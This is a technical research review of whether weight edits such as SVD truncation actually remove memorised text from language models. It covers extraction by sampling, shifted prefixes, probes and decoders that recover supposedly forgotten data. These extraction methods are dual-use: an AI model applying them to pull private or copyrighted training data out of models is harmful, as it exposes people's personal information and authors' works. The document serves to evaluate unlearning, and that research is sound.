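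The smallest components can also matter more than their size suggests. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports tests on the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into token scores. Deleting the smallest 20% of its components raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 more than deleting a random 20%, depending on the model. A difference of 1.24 would make perplexity about 3.5 times as high as after the random deletion. The unembedding has a different function from a gate projection, so these results don't predict what would happen at layer 21, but they are a reason to be cautious about ranking components by size.

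In *LowRankArena*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several compression methods under the same conditions, and some of their results resemble the K-FAC pattern. They compressed Qwen3-8B-Base to 80% with SVD-LLM, which weights each matrix by its typical inputs before truncating it. Average accuracy on seven general tests fell from 70.4% to 59.5%, while accuracy on multiple-choice maths fell from 72.9% to 35.5%. Guessing would score about 36% on the general tests and 25% on the maths. The compressed model kept about 69% of the original model's advantage over guessing on the general tests, but only 22% on maths.

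That contrast doesn't appear with every method. In Llama-3.1-8B, MoDeGPT, another low-rank method, reduced maths accuracy only from 43.7% to 40.7%, while the average on general tests fell from 71.6% to 59.0%. Much of that fall came from one general test, on which the compressed model had become strongly biased towards one answer. Without that test, maths and general ability held up about equally well.

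Low-rank compression can also harm reasoning. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, restricted Mistral-7B's activations to the half of their directions with the most variance. Perplexity rose by 17%, close to the rise after the SVD edit to OLMo-2 7B, although this method doesn't truncate the weights. Accuracy fell from 54.1% to 42.8% on a test of factual recall, and from 49.8% to 41.2% on BIG-Bench Hard. The K-FAC edit to OLMo-2 raised perplexity by 20% but lowered its BIG-Bench Hard score by only 2.4 points.

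### How far these results apply to a single layer

Truncating one layer should do much less harm than truncating all of them, and on average probably less than an equal share of the total. Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, compressed each layer of two models separately, then compressed the layers cumulatively, starting from the last. The total error was larger than the sum of the separate errors, especially in Llama 3.2-3B, because distortions grew as they passed through later layers.

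The loss of ability also depends on which layers and matrices are compressed. With 10% compression spread evenly, Llama 3-8B's average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.8%. When Thoma and colleagues chose where to cut based on estimated damage, it fell only to 61.8%. They also found that the up and down projections were much more sensitive than the query and key matrices in attention. Because of this sensitivity, it matters more that we don't know for certain how severely the SVD edit cut OLMo-2's up and down projections.

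A single layer can still be important for mathematics. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) describes an experiment that switched off whole layers of Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, one at a time. Maths scores fell by 60% to 80% without a critical layer, while the largest drops on TriviaQA were 10% to 30%. Switching off a layer is much more drastic than truncating its gate, so these figures are closer to a worst case. Chen and colleagues' milder truncation changed Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score only slightly, though they weren't trying to suppress recitation.

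The SVD edit to OLMo-2 7B therefore probably did not cause a collapse like the one seen after plain whole-model truncation. It could still have substantially weakened the model's arithmetic, and this might not show up in the model's perplexity or the printed samples.

### Memorised answers or rarely used machinery?

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorised the answers to particular problems, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it seldom uses on ordinary text. Either way, the relevant connections would have low average curvature, so the K-FAC edit would delete them.

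A model could memorise a table of sums for small numbers, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. If it relies on such a table, errors after the edit should be concentrated on sums that were rare in the training data, and the unedited model should also do worse on those sums. If the edit instead damaged a general procedure for addition, errors should depend on the steps a sum requires, such as carrying a digit, rather than on how often that sum appeared in training. Wrong answers might then be nearly correct. The answer of 220 in the sheep problem has only one wrong digit, which fits a damaged procedure slightly better, but the model could also have recalled 100 + 160 incorrectly.

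Earlier research on arithmetic in language models partly supports both views. Merullo and colleagues cite one study in which models added numbers using a form of trigonometry, and another that found a collection of narrow rules of thumb. Goodfire mentions components that handle addition only for particular ranges of numbers. Such a component would be more general than a memorised sum, but still used rarely enough in ordinary text for the edit to delete it.

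The activations don't show which explanation is right either. In the layers changed by the K-FAC edit, SimpleMath problems activated the low-curvature directions more strongly, relative to the high-curvature ones, than ordinary text did. We would expect this under either explanation, because low average curvature shows that typical text depends little on a connection but doesn't show what the connection does.

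The model must have stored facts such as the name of a company's chief executive, because they can't be calculated. The edit could have damaged the individual facts or the mechanism for retrieving that kind of fact. Damage to individual facts should mostly affect obscure companies, while damage to retrieval should affect famous ones too. Merullo and colleagues compared whole categories, so their results can't distinguish the two.

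If arithmetic depends on memorised answers, an edit that broadly suppresses memorised text may be bound to damage it. A more selective edit could leave arithmetic alone if it depends on separate mechanisms. BSN kept most of the model's arithmetic, but it also left most of the historical quotes intact, so it doesn't show that broad suppression is possible without damaging arithmetic. The SVD edit suppressed the quotes almost as well as the K-FAC edit did. If a GSM8K test found little damage after the SVD edit, that would be good evidence that an edit can suppress memorised text and spare arithmetic.

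## Does the text still come out in altered form or under altered prompts?

An edited model can fail the exact greedy test and still produce most of a passage. It may change a few words, recite the passage only in some random samples, or need a slightly different prompt. Merullo and colleagues looked for altered text and tried altered prompts after the SVD edit to OLMo-2, but used greedy decoding throughout. We therefore have to infer from work on unedited models what the edited ones would recite under random sampling.

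### Near-verbatim output

Merullo and colleagues counted loose matches as well as exact ones. They used the Levenshtein distance d, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tokens into another. For a suffix of L tokens, the output is a loose match if 1 − d/L is at least 0.75. This allows up to 12 edits in a 48-token Dolma suffix and up to two in the last eight tokens of a quote.

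| Model | Edit | Loose matches, Dolma | Loose matches, quotes | Average d/L, Dolma | Average d/L, quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | SVD | 6.8% | 30.4% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-2 7B | K-FAC | 8.8% | 23.8% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| OLMo-2 7B | BSN | 11.0% | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-2 1B | SVD | 6.3% | 48.5% | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| OLMo-2 1B | K-FAC | 7.2% | 39.9% | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-2 1B | BSN | 5.0% | 66.0% | 0.90 | 0.25 |

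The SVD-edited 7B model produced about twice as many loose matches as exact ones. It reproduced 34 of 500 Dolma passages at least loosely, including 15 exactly, and 156 of 512 quotes at least loosely, including about 90 exactly. The 1B model still reproduced nearly half of the quotes at least loosely.

The SVD and K-FAC edits were practically tied on exact recitation in the 7B model. On the loose scores, however, the SVD edit left about 34 more quotes in recognisable form than the K-FAC edit, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The SVD edit did slightly better on Dolma, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

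An average distance of 0.75 means that a typical Dolma output needs about 36 edits to match its 48-token suffix. The remaining similarity of about a quarter doesn't all come from memory, because a model can predict many words of a passage it wasn't trained on. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) measured this by training two copies of a small Pythia model from the same checkpoint, with a set of new passages in the training data of only one. The other copy still correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the first had memorised. That figure isn't directly comparable with the one for OLMo-2, since the second copy was given the true text before each token it predicted. Merullo and colleagues report no edit distances for text outside OLMo-2's training data, so it is unclear how much of the remaining similarity is a trace of memorisation.

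The misquoted Bible verse about a pearl shows why edit distance is useful. The SVD-edited 7B model dropped two words, changed a third and then continued the verse. Counted in words, the edit distance is three, but a position-by-position comparison would mark almost every later word as wrong because each now appears two places earlier.

The sample with a Swedish postal address is more relevant to privacy. The unedited model continues it with a box number, a postcode, a town and a switchboard number. The SVD-edited model gives all the digits of the box number and postcode, with a stray 3 between them. It omits the town and gets one digit of the area code and the end of the phone number wrong. These errors make the phone number useless, but a reader could probably reconstruct the postal address.

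In other samples, the memorised text seems to be gone. After an Emily Dickinson line about heaven being out of reach, the unedited model continues with the poem's line about an apple on a tree. The edited model writes "I yearn—to understand", which keeps Dickinson's dashes but none of the words that should follow.

### Recitation under random sampling

Suppose an edited model gives one token of a 48-token suffix a probability of 0.4 and a rival token 0.6, while each of the other 47 has a probability of 0.99. Greedy decoding always picks the rival and never recites the passage. If the model instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it recites the whole suffix with probability

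0.4 × 0.99⁴⁷ ≈ 0.25,

or about one time in four. Someone who asked for ten samples would have a 94% chance of getting the passage at least once.

Probabilistic extraction measures the chance that a model reproduces a passage over repeated attempts. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) calls a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the model has a probability of at least p of producing the exact suffix at least once in n attempts. With a fixed prompt and independent samples, this probability is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the probability of getting the suffix in one attempt. To find q, a tester multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each true token given the true text before it. One pass through the model supplies all of them, so the tester doesn't need to draw samples.

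*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a 50-token suffix as extracted if q, the probability of generating the whole suffix, is at least 0.1%. This requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token. The paper used top-k sampling with k = 40, which samples each token from the 40 most probable.

To check that lucky guesses wouldn't reach the 0.1% threshold, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on books published after the Llama 3.1 models were trained. In one, a novel, only suffixes from the copyright notice and some popular quotes reached a probability of 10⁻¹³%. A memorised suffix can therefore fall well below the threshold and still be far more likely than a guess.

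They then tested 14 models on 200 books, using overlapping passages that started about every ten characters. Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were exceptions. In Llama 3.1 70B, 90.89% of the first Harry Potter novel lay within suffixes that the model would produce at least 1% of the time, and 43.26% within suffixes it would produce at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the share at the 1% threshold was 0.38%.

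Averages hide such differences. The same model could recite only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the whole collection of books. The score of 3.0% after the SVD edit is also an average over passages from many documents, so it doesn't rule out that the edited model can still recite most of some particular work.

Sampling can produce less recitation than greedy decoding. If a model gives every token of a 48-token suffix a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding recites the suffix every time, while a single random sample does so only 0.6% of the time. But greedy decoding understates how many passages someone could extract by sampling repeatedly.

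This matters because an SVD edit may not lower the probabilities of memorised tokens very far. In the example above, the suffix could contain seven tokens with a probability of 0.4, rather than one such token, and q would still be just above 0.1%. Neither Cooper and colleagues, who measured unedited models, nor Merullo and colleagues show how many passages an SVD-edited model would recite under sampling. Measuring this would take little compute, because the single pass that Merullo and colleagues used to find memorised passages also gives the probabilities needed to calculate q.

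### Near-verbatim text in random samples

Counting only exact suffixes misses samples with a changed comma or a missing word. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) therefore add up the probabilities of all continuations within a few edits of the true suffix. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produces the exact suffix with a probability of 14.3% and a slightly different version with a probability of 14.8%. Greedy decoding picks the second version and so fails the exact test. The near-verbatim versions, including the exact one, have a combined probability of at least 71.6%.

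Calculating the total exactly is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with up to two substitutions. Estimating it by random sampling can take around 100,000 samples per passage if the probability is near the 0.1% threshold. Cooper and colleagues use a form of beam search instead:

1. Start from the prefix and extend it with each of the 40 most probable next tokens.
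2. Keep the 20 most probable partial continuations and extend each of them in the same way.
3. Repeat until the continuations are as long as the suffix, and keep all of the up to 800 candidates from the last step.
4. Add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix.

The result is a lower bound because the search may discard some near-verbatim continuations. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples.

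The table shows, for each measure, the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data that the unedited 32-billion-parameter model could reproduce.

| | Exact suffix | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The broadest measure finds more than four times as many passages as the exact greedy test. The rates stayed near zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training data ended, so the extra passages are unlikely to be guesses.

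Cooper and colleagues also tested the unedited 7B version, which is the same size as the larger model that Merullo and colleagues edited. For nearly half of the passages it could reproduce at least approximately, the exact suffix had a probability of zero. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, this happens whenever one of the true tokens ranks below 40th. An edit could push a single token of a memorised passage below that rank. The passage would then count as suppressed in any exact-match test, with greedy decoding or sampling, even if the model often produced a near-copy.

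We can't tell from these results how much the SVD edit's scores would rise under the broader measure. Going from greedy to probabilistic extraction multiplied the exact score for the unedited 32B model by 2.3, but an edit may change the probabilities so that this ratio no longer holds. The loose scores for OLMo-2 7B only partly show the effect of the broader measure. They allow up to a quarter of the suffix to differ, where Cooper and colleagues allow a tenth, but they count only greedy output.

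### Shifted prefixes

An edit may also break only the link between a particular prompt and the start of the suffix. If the prompt in the sampling example already includes the token with probability 0.4, greedy decoding reproduces everything after it. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested for this using passages that the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model had memorised, each with a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens. After applying older unlearning methods to the model, they moved the end of the prompt up to 20 tokens into the suffix, or cut tokens from the start of the prompt. For each passage, they recorded the longest exact match across all these prompts.

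Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test on OLMo-2, probably the 7B version, though they don't say which. The table gives the average length of the exact match in tokens.

| Model | Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | Gradient ascent (training the model to predict the passages badly) | 19 | 35 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | Sparse fine-tuning (the same, for a small share of the weights) | 23 | 36 |
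| GPT-Neo 125M | Neuron pruning (switching off hidden units) | 4 | 14 |
| OLMo-2 | SVD edit | 6.3 | 12.8 |
| OLMo-2 | K-FAC edit | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| OLMo-2 | BSN | 4.6 | 9.8 |

Merullo and colleagues conclude that their edits and BSN are much less sensitive to shifted prompts than the older methods. Shifted prompts raised the average match by only 6.5 tokens after the SVD edit, compared with 16 after gradient ascent and 13 after sparse fine-tuning. But their comparison leaves out neuron pruning, whose results were close to the SVD edit's. In relative terms, the SVD edit also looks no better than gradient ascent, because its average match doubled.

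Some of the increase would occur even if the model had no memory of the passages. Taking the longest of many matches always favours the shifted prompts. A model with an independent 50% chance of getting each token right would match one token on average from a single prompt, but its longest match from 21 successive starting points would average nearly four. Prompts that extend into the suffix also reveal part of the text the model is meant to produce. More generally, Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests introduce so much new information that they may re-teach the model what it was supposed to have forgotten. Like the other tests, the shifted-prefix test needs a control model that never trained on the passages, which Merullo and colleagues did not include.

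After the SVD edit, shifted prompts mostly brought back longer fragments, not whole suffixes. The standard deviation of the match lengths was 8.9 tokens with the original prompts and 9.2 with the shifted ones. It would have grown much more if shifting the prompt had restored a few passages completely and left the rest unchanged. With an average match of 12.8 tokens and a standard deviation of 9.2, at most about 6% of the passages can have matched on all 48 tokens. In GPT-Neo, by contrast, the share of passages that matched in full rose from 22% to 56% for gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning.

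BSN's average match was shorter than the SVD edit's, but its standard deviation under shifted prompts was 14.4, so its results were probably more all-or-nothing. This fits the printed samples, where BSN usually made the model repeat "measure" from the start but left a few passages untouched.

Huang and colleagues also propose a reason why altered prompts work. In the copy of the Pythia model that had memorised the new passages, they replaced the internal activations at individual prefix positions with activations from unrelated text. This changed only some of the memorised tokens, and the share that depended on the prefix was smaller later in the suffix. Many later tokens depended on nearby words, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. No single position in the prefix held the whole passage. An edit that disrupts the model's response to one prefix may therefore preserve much of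 what the model needs to continue the passage from the middle.

The activations that mattered were mostly in the middle layers and seemed to encode meaning more than exact wording. Huang and colleagues therefore also replaced individual words in the prompt with similar ones, which raised the average match from 19 to 31 tokens after gradient ascent and from 4 to 11 after neuron pruning. Merullo and colleagues report only the test with shifted prompts, so it isn't known whether a reworded prefix would recover text after an SVD edit.

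Longer prompts are another gap in the evidence. Cooper and colleagues (2025) varied the prefix from 25 to 800 tokens and found that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce more of the books it had trained on when given longer prefixes. The gains levelled off, and the model still reproduced little of some books. Given a few pages of a book, an SVD-edited model might recite a passage that it fails to continue from a 64-token prefix, but this is an inference from unedited models.

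### Facts that models were supposed to forget

Researchers have found a larger gap between the results of ordinary and altered prompts when models unlearn facts. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft Research presented in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026), compared six unlearning methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned facts about invented authors. Several methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of forgetting, yet adversarial prompts still drew out the facts in 72.8% to 84.3% of responses for the four methods tested this way, compared with 87.5% without unlearning. None of the six methods was an SVD edit, and the test accepted a fact in any wording, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an SVD-edited model would reproduce a passage word for word.

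## Can the memorised text still be detected inside the edited model?

Tests with prompts can find only what the model writes. An edited model's internal activations may also hold information about a passage, which researchers can look for with a probe. No published study seems to have probed a model after an SVD edit. The closest evidence is in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, where Rupa and Andy (2026) probed a small model after other kinds of edit and could still detect memorised text even when the model had almost stopped reciting it.

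### How a probe works

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Let h be the residual stream at some layer after the model has processed a text. Training finds a vector w, called the probe's direction, and a number b such that w·h + b is positive for one group of texts, here memorised passages, and negative for another. Training the probe doesn't change the model's weights.

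If the probe also classifies new texts correctly, the activations must contain something that distinguishes the two groups, though this may be style or vocabulary rather than memorisation. The test has to use new texts because h has hundreds or thousands of entries, enough for a probe to separate almost any two small groups of texts, even randomly chosen ones.

Rupa and Andy test each probe on a passage it hasn't seen. They pair every memorised passage, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, with a paraphrase in a similar style that the model hasn't memorised. They place each text after 24 different neutral contexts and record the residual stream at the last token. They train the probe on all the pairs except one to tell memorised passages from paraphrases, then use it to classify the remaining pair. They repeat this for every pair and average the results. To do well, the probe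 has to rely on something that different memorised passages have in common.

Two null tests measure how well a probe can do without memorisation to detect. The pure-distinguishability null applies the same procedure to unmemorised text, using a second set of paraphrases. The shuffled-label null assigns the labels at random. Rupa and Andy define the memorisation-specific gap as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the pure-distinguishability null.

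In Pythia-70M, accuracy after the last layer was 0.992, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It was 0.455 for the pure-distinguishability null, a gap of 0.537, and 0.549 for the shuffled-label null. The table shows the results for all three models in the main comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Memorised passages | Average gap | Largest gap | Location of largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 8 | +0.347 | +0.537 | after layer 6 of 6 |
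| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 7 | +0.191 | +0.449 | after layer 21 of 24 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 5 | +0.297 | +0.471 | after layer 11 of 32 |

In four Pythia models with 70 million to one billion parameters, the average gap ranged from 0.274 to 0.334 and showed no clear trend with size.

### Does the probe detect memorisation?

The most serious doubt comes from a version of Pythia-70M with random weights, which has memorised nothing. On a set of seven passages, its average gap was 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model. About 58% of the trained model's gap may therefore come from differences between the texts. The pure-distinguishability null evidently doesn't account for all of these differences, perhaps because a well-known text differs from its paraphrase more than two paraphrases differ from each other.

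Rupa and Andy reply that the gap appears at different depths in the random and trained networks. In the random network, it was largest after layer 1 (0.327) and had vanished after layer 6 (−0.042). In the trained network, it reached 0.643 after layer 4 and was still 0.241 after layer 6. They base their claims on these deeper layers.

This reply is reasonable, but the pattern across layers depends heavily on the choice of passages. The eight-passage set in the table adds only the opening line of a Python script, yet this raises the gap after layer 6 from 0.241 to 0.537 and lowers the gap after layer 4 from 0.643 to 0.430. Using 24 contexts doesn't solve this, because they all contain the same few passages.

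Some of these passages also don't meet this report's definition of memorised text. Rupa and Andy selected them by average log-probability, and Pythia-70M gives the tokens of the BSD software licence a geometric mean probability of about 14%. At that level, the model would be unlikely to reproduce the licence word for word.

A larger test on Pythia-70M deals with both problems. Rupa and Andy took 4,000 documents from the Pile, which is the model's training data, and measured how often the model's top prediction was the true next token. The 30 highest-scoring passages averaged 98%. They compared these with passages from the same parts of the Pile that averaged 35%, so this test doesn't rely on paraphrases. After layer 3, the probe's accuracy on unseen passages was 0.965, and the gap was 0.413. Over 200 random shuffles of the labels, accuracy averaged 0.556, which is 10.5 standard deviations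 below the accuracy with the true labels.

This is the best evidence that the probe detects something related to memorisation. However, 28 of the 30 passages came from GitHub, and a model can often continue repetitive code or data without having memorised it, so the probe might be detecting predictable text instead.

Other controls test the effects of style and vocabulary. When Rupa and Andy applied the GPT-2 Medium probe to 19 unmemorised legal passages, it labelled 93.9% of them as memorised at the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up a vector for each token, but only 14.9% after layer 21. Formal style therefore causes many false positives at the input but far fewer in the deeper layers. In Pythia-70M, they also compared 12 memorised continuations with controls that had the same prefix and similar tokens. Accuracy was between 0.590 and 0.727, better than chance but far below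 the 0.992 of the main test, so much of the higher figure probably reflects differences in wording.

### What remained after other edits

To study edits, Rupa and Andy trained a four-layer, character-level transformer with about 810,000 parameters. They trained it on nine short secrets, which it memorised, and on nine control prefixes.

They then tried two ways of stopping the recitation. The first was MEMIT, which changes feed-forward weights so that chosen prompts no longer lead to the old output. The second was distillation, which trained the model that had memorised the secrets (the student) to imitate the output probabilities of another model (the teacher). The teacher had the same architecture and was trained on the same prefixes, but with a new random continuation each time, so it had no fixed text to memorise.

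The last five columns of the table show the probe's accuracy on unseen prefixes.

| Model | Lowest probability of a secret | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.656 | 0.739 | 0.883 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| After MEMIT | 0.000084 | 0.656 | 0.739 | 0.867 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Distilled student | 0.000026 | 0.656 | 0.733 | 0.867 | 0.922 | 0.917 |
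| Teacher | 0.0000072 | 0.661 | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.589 | 0.533 |

MEMIT almost eliminated recall of at least one secret, but the probe still scored 1.000. The memorised text remained detectable even though the edit noticeably damaged the model, raising its perplexity from 1.40 to 1.90.

The distillation result is more informative because the teacher is a counterfactual model. The teacher's highest score, 0.661, was at the embedding layer, where the other models scored almost the same, so this score doesn't depend on memorisation. After layer 3, the teacher scored 0.589 and the student 0.922. The student had learned to imitate the teacher's output, but its activations still distinguished the secrets' prefixes from the controls.

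The probe results probably don't come from the edits themselves, although an edit aimed at particular secrets could leave a trace that a probe might detect. The scores after MEMIT are nearly the same as the original model's, and the distillation data treated the secrets and controls alike.

Only one intervention reduced both recall and the probe's score to chance. In a related model with a single secret, Rupa and Andy set the embeddings of the secret's tokens to zero. The probability of the secret fell by more than five orders of magnitude, and the probe scored 0.500. This is hardly practical, because each token was a single character that the model could then no longer recognise in any text.

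These results may not carry over to text that a large model memorised in pretraining. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it memorised a secret, then tested a probe trained on passages the model had already memorised. The probe scored 0.500 on the secret at almost every depth. The two kinds of memorisation seem to leave different traces, so an edit might affect one without affecting the other.

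A detectable trace doesn't have to be part of the mechanism that recites the text. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the residual stream of Pythia-70M after layer 4, the average log-probability per token changed by at most 0.116 for any memorised passage. A fall of that size lowers a token's probability by about 11%. This helps explain how an edit can stop recitation and leave the trace intact. The trace alone therefore doesn't prove that the model could recite the passage again, although in the four-layer model, brief retraining on a secret did restore the model's ability to recite it.

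### Why a score below chance is not erasure

Rupa and Andy also tried to remove the trace with a method they call probe-geometry alignment. It repeatedly fits a probe at each chosen depth and trains the model until memorised and control texts have similar values along the probe's direction. In the four-layer model, this reduced the probe's accuracy after the last layer from 1.000 to 0.189. In a May 2026 version of the paper, they described scores below chance as "a stronger erasure than mere randomization".

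The revised version rejects this interpretation. A probe with no information should be right about half the time, whereas one that is right 18.9% of the time reaches an accuracy of 0.811 if its answers are reversed. The revised version therefore reports the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. At the depths where alignment seemed to have worked best, this corrected score was 0.893 in Pythia-70M and 0.939 in GPT-2 Medium.

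The correction can also mislead, because it can make a probe that scores badly by chance look successful. With seven passages, an uninformative probe gets an average corrected score of 0.656. In Mistral-7B, the score of 0.583 at two of the aligned depths is therefore no evidence of a remaining trace there, though the probe still reached 0.881 at another depth.

Leave-one-out testing can also produce a score below chance without any reversed signal. Suppose that alignment has made memorised passages and their paraphrases equal on average along some direction. For three passages, the remaining differences (memorised minus paraphrase) might be +2, −1 and −1. A probe trained on the last two learns that memorised text has lower values, so it gets the first one wrong. A probe trained on the first and either of the others learns the opposite and gets the remaining passage wrong. The accuracy is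 zero, although the direction might be useless for classifying a new passage. Testing the probe on passages not used in the alignment would help to distinguish this effect from a real reversal.

### Reading out the words

A probe that only classifies passages as memorised or not can't reveal what they say, and the tester has to supply the passages. Recovering the words from the activations is harder, but two studies of other edits suggest it is sometimes possible.

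In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) edited facts in GPT-J with methods including ROME, a predecessor of MEMIT that changes a single feed-forward matrix. They then searched for the answers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream of an earlier layer. This ranks tokens by how strongly the model would favour them if it stopped at that layer. With 20 guesses per fact, they recovered the supposedly deleted answer from intermediate layers in up to 38% of cases.

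This attack succeeds if the correct answer is among 20 candidates. If the question asks for a country, a model might include the right one without having stored the fact. Recovering memorised text would require dozens of correct tokens in the right order.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, came closer to recovering whole passages. They applied several unlearning methods to a version of LLaMA2-7B that others had fine-tuned on news articles. Three of the methods reduced the model's score for reproducing the articles from 56.3 to 0.3 or less, where 100 would be a perfect match. They then trained a new output matrix for each layer to turn its activations into text, using 80% of the material to be forgotten for training and the rest for testing. The new matrices still recovered a significant amount of the articles' wording from several layers.

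One example question was about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a party. After unlearning, the model answered 2004, while the output matrix trained on layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that information can be present in the final activations without affecting the output. Suppose moving along some direction in the residual stream raises every token's score by the same amount. Softmax cancels this change, so the output probabilities stay the same, but a probe can still use the direction.

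It is unclear how much of the recovered text the model had stored. Each new output matrix has about 130 million weights and was trained on similar articles, so it could have learned to guess common phrases. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models with the original, but not with a model that never trained on the articles. Their results show that simple probes can miss information. The unlearning method RMU had performed well against linear probes on hazardous biology questions, but it leaked more than other methods when the probe could write free text.

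### Old facts in attention heads

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied "superficial editing" to find out where a model keeps information that an edit was supposed to replace. In superficial editing, the edited model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but returns to the old one in certain contexts. For example, they edited a model to place the headquarters of the Canadian broadcaster CTV in London instead of Toronto, then put a Wikipedia summary about Toronto before the prompt.

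In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, these prefixes brought back the old answer in 55% of cases after ROME and 53% after MEMIT. These rates overstate how often such prefixes would work in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases where they had already worked against an edited model.

To find out how the prefix affected the edited model's answer, researchers ran the model with and without it. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the run with the prefix into the run without it, one layer at a time. Copying it in late layers made the old answer more probable than the new one. Logit lens results suggested that attention was responsible, because some late attention modules raised the old answer's probability while the feed-forward blocks lowered it.

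They then switched off the attention heads whose own output gave the old answer a probability above 10%. In models edited with ROME, this reduced the model's probability for the old answer from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised its probability for the new answer from 16.5% to 20.7%. The result was similar in models edited with MEMIT.

Xie and colleagues next applied SVD to the matrix through which each of these heads writes to the residual stream. They removed the left singular vectors (the output directions uᵢ) one at a time to see which contributed most to the old answer, then removed the most important ones together while the model ran. The table shows the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct after ROME edits.

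| Singular vectors removed from the selected heads | Probability of old answer | Probability of new answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 16.1% |
| Top 5% | 52.8% | 20.5% |
| Top 10% | 48.6% | 22.7% |
| Top 20% | 43.4% | 25.1% |

A head in this model has at most 128 singular components, so the top 5% is only about six. In all three models tested, removing the top 20% reduced the old answer's probability by 13 to 19 percentage points.

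This is evidence that these directions play a causal role, but they may not store facts. Every kind of prefix in the test mentioned the old answer, so the heads might have been copying it from the prompt. Xie and colleagues also don't report the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads or vectors, but general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation because the new answer became more probable.

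A smaller experiment, covering only 50 prompts, partly addresses the point about copying. Xie and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget information, then searched for prompt suffixes that brought it back. The suffixes didn't have to mention the answer. Removing the top 5% of singular vectors from the selected heads reduced the answer's probability from 54.0% to 35.1%, and removing the top 10% reduced it to 29.0%.

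Xie and colleagues selected vectors by their effect on one answer, not by their singular values, so none of this supports deleting the smallest singular components.

### What an edit to one layer leaves unchanged

If the layer count starts from zero, the SVD edit to OLMo-2 7B changes only the feed-forward block of the 22nd layer. The 21 layers before it keep their weights and receive the same input, so they produce the same activations for any given text. A probe trained on these activations that can detect memorised text in the original model must therefore detect it equally well in the edited one.

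Nobody seems to have tested whether OLMo-2 has such a trace in its earlier layers. In Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers, the gap was largest after layer 11, well before the first layer edited in OLMo-2. The same argument applies to the K-FAC edit, which starts two layers later than the SVD edit.

The layers after the edited block also keep their weights, but they receive a changed residual stream. The May version of Rupa and Andy's paper suggests that later layers can rebuild a trace. When they removed the probe's direction after layer 4 of Pythia-70M, the gap there fell from 0.44 to −0.19. Two layers later it was 0.42, slightly higher than without the intervention. But they removed only one direction, and truncating a gate projection changes the activations differently.

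The attention heads are another possible route for memorised text. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the heads that Xie and colleagues examined most closely after ROME edits were in layers 23 to 31. If OLMo-2 uses similar heads for recitation, they could still draw on what earlier layers extracted from the prefix, because the SVD edit leaves their weights intact. This is an inference from edited facts to memorised passages. But in the output tests, the edited model recited only 3.0% of the Dolma set, so the later layers don't restore most passages on their own.

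Researchers could test this by training probes on OLMo-2 7B, before and after the SVD edit, to distinguish memorised Dolma passages from equally predictable passages that the model doesn't recite. Probe scores can't change in the layers before the edited block, so the useful measurements would come from the layers after it.

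## Can the text be brought back by changing the weights again?

Merullo and colleagues write that their edits "likely suffer from a tendency for memorized data to resurface" when someone trains or disturbs the model further. They cite earlier unlearning research for this, but their own stress tests changed the prompts, not the weights.

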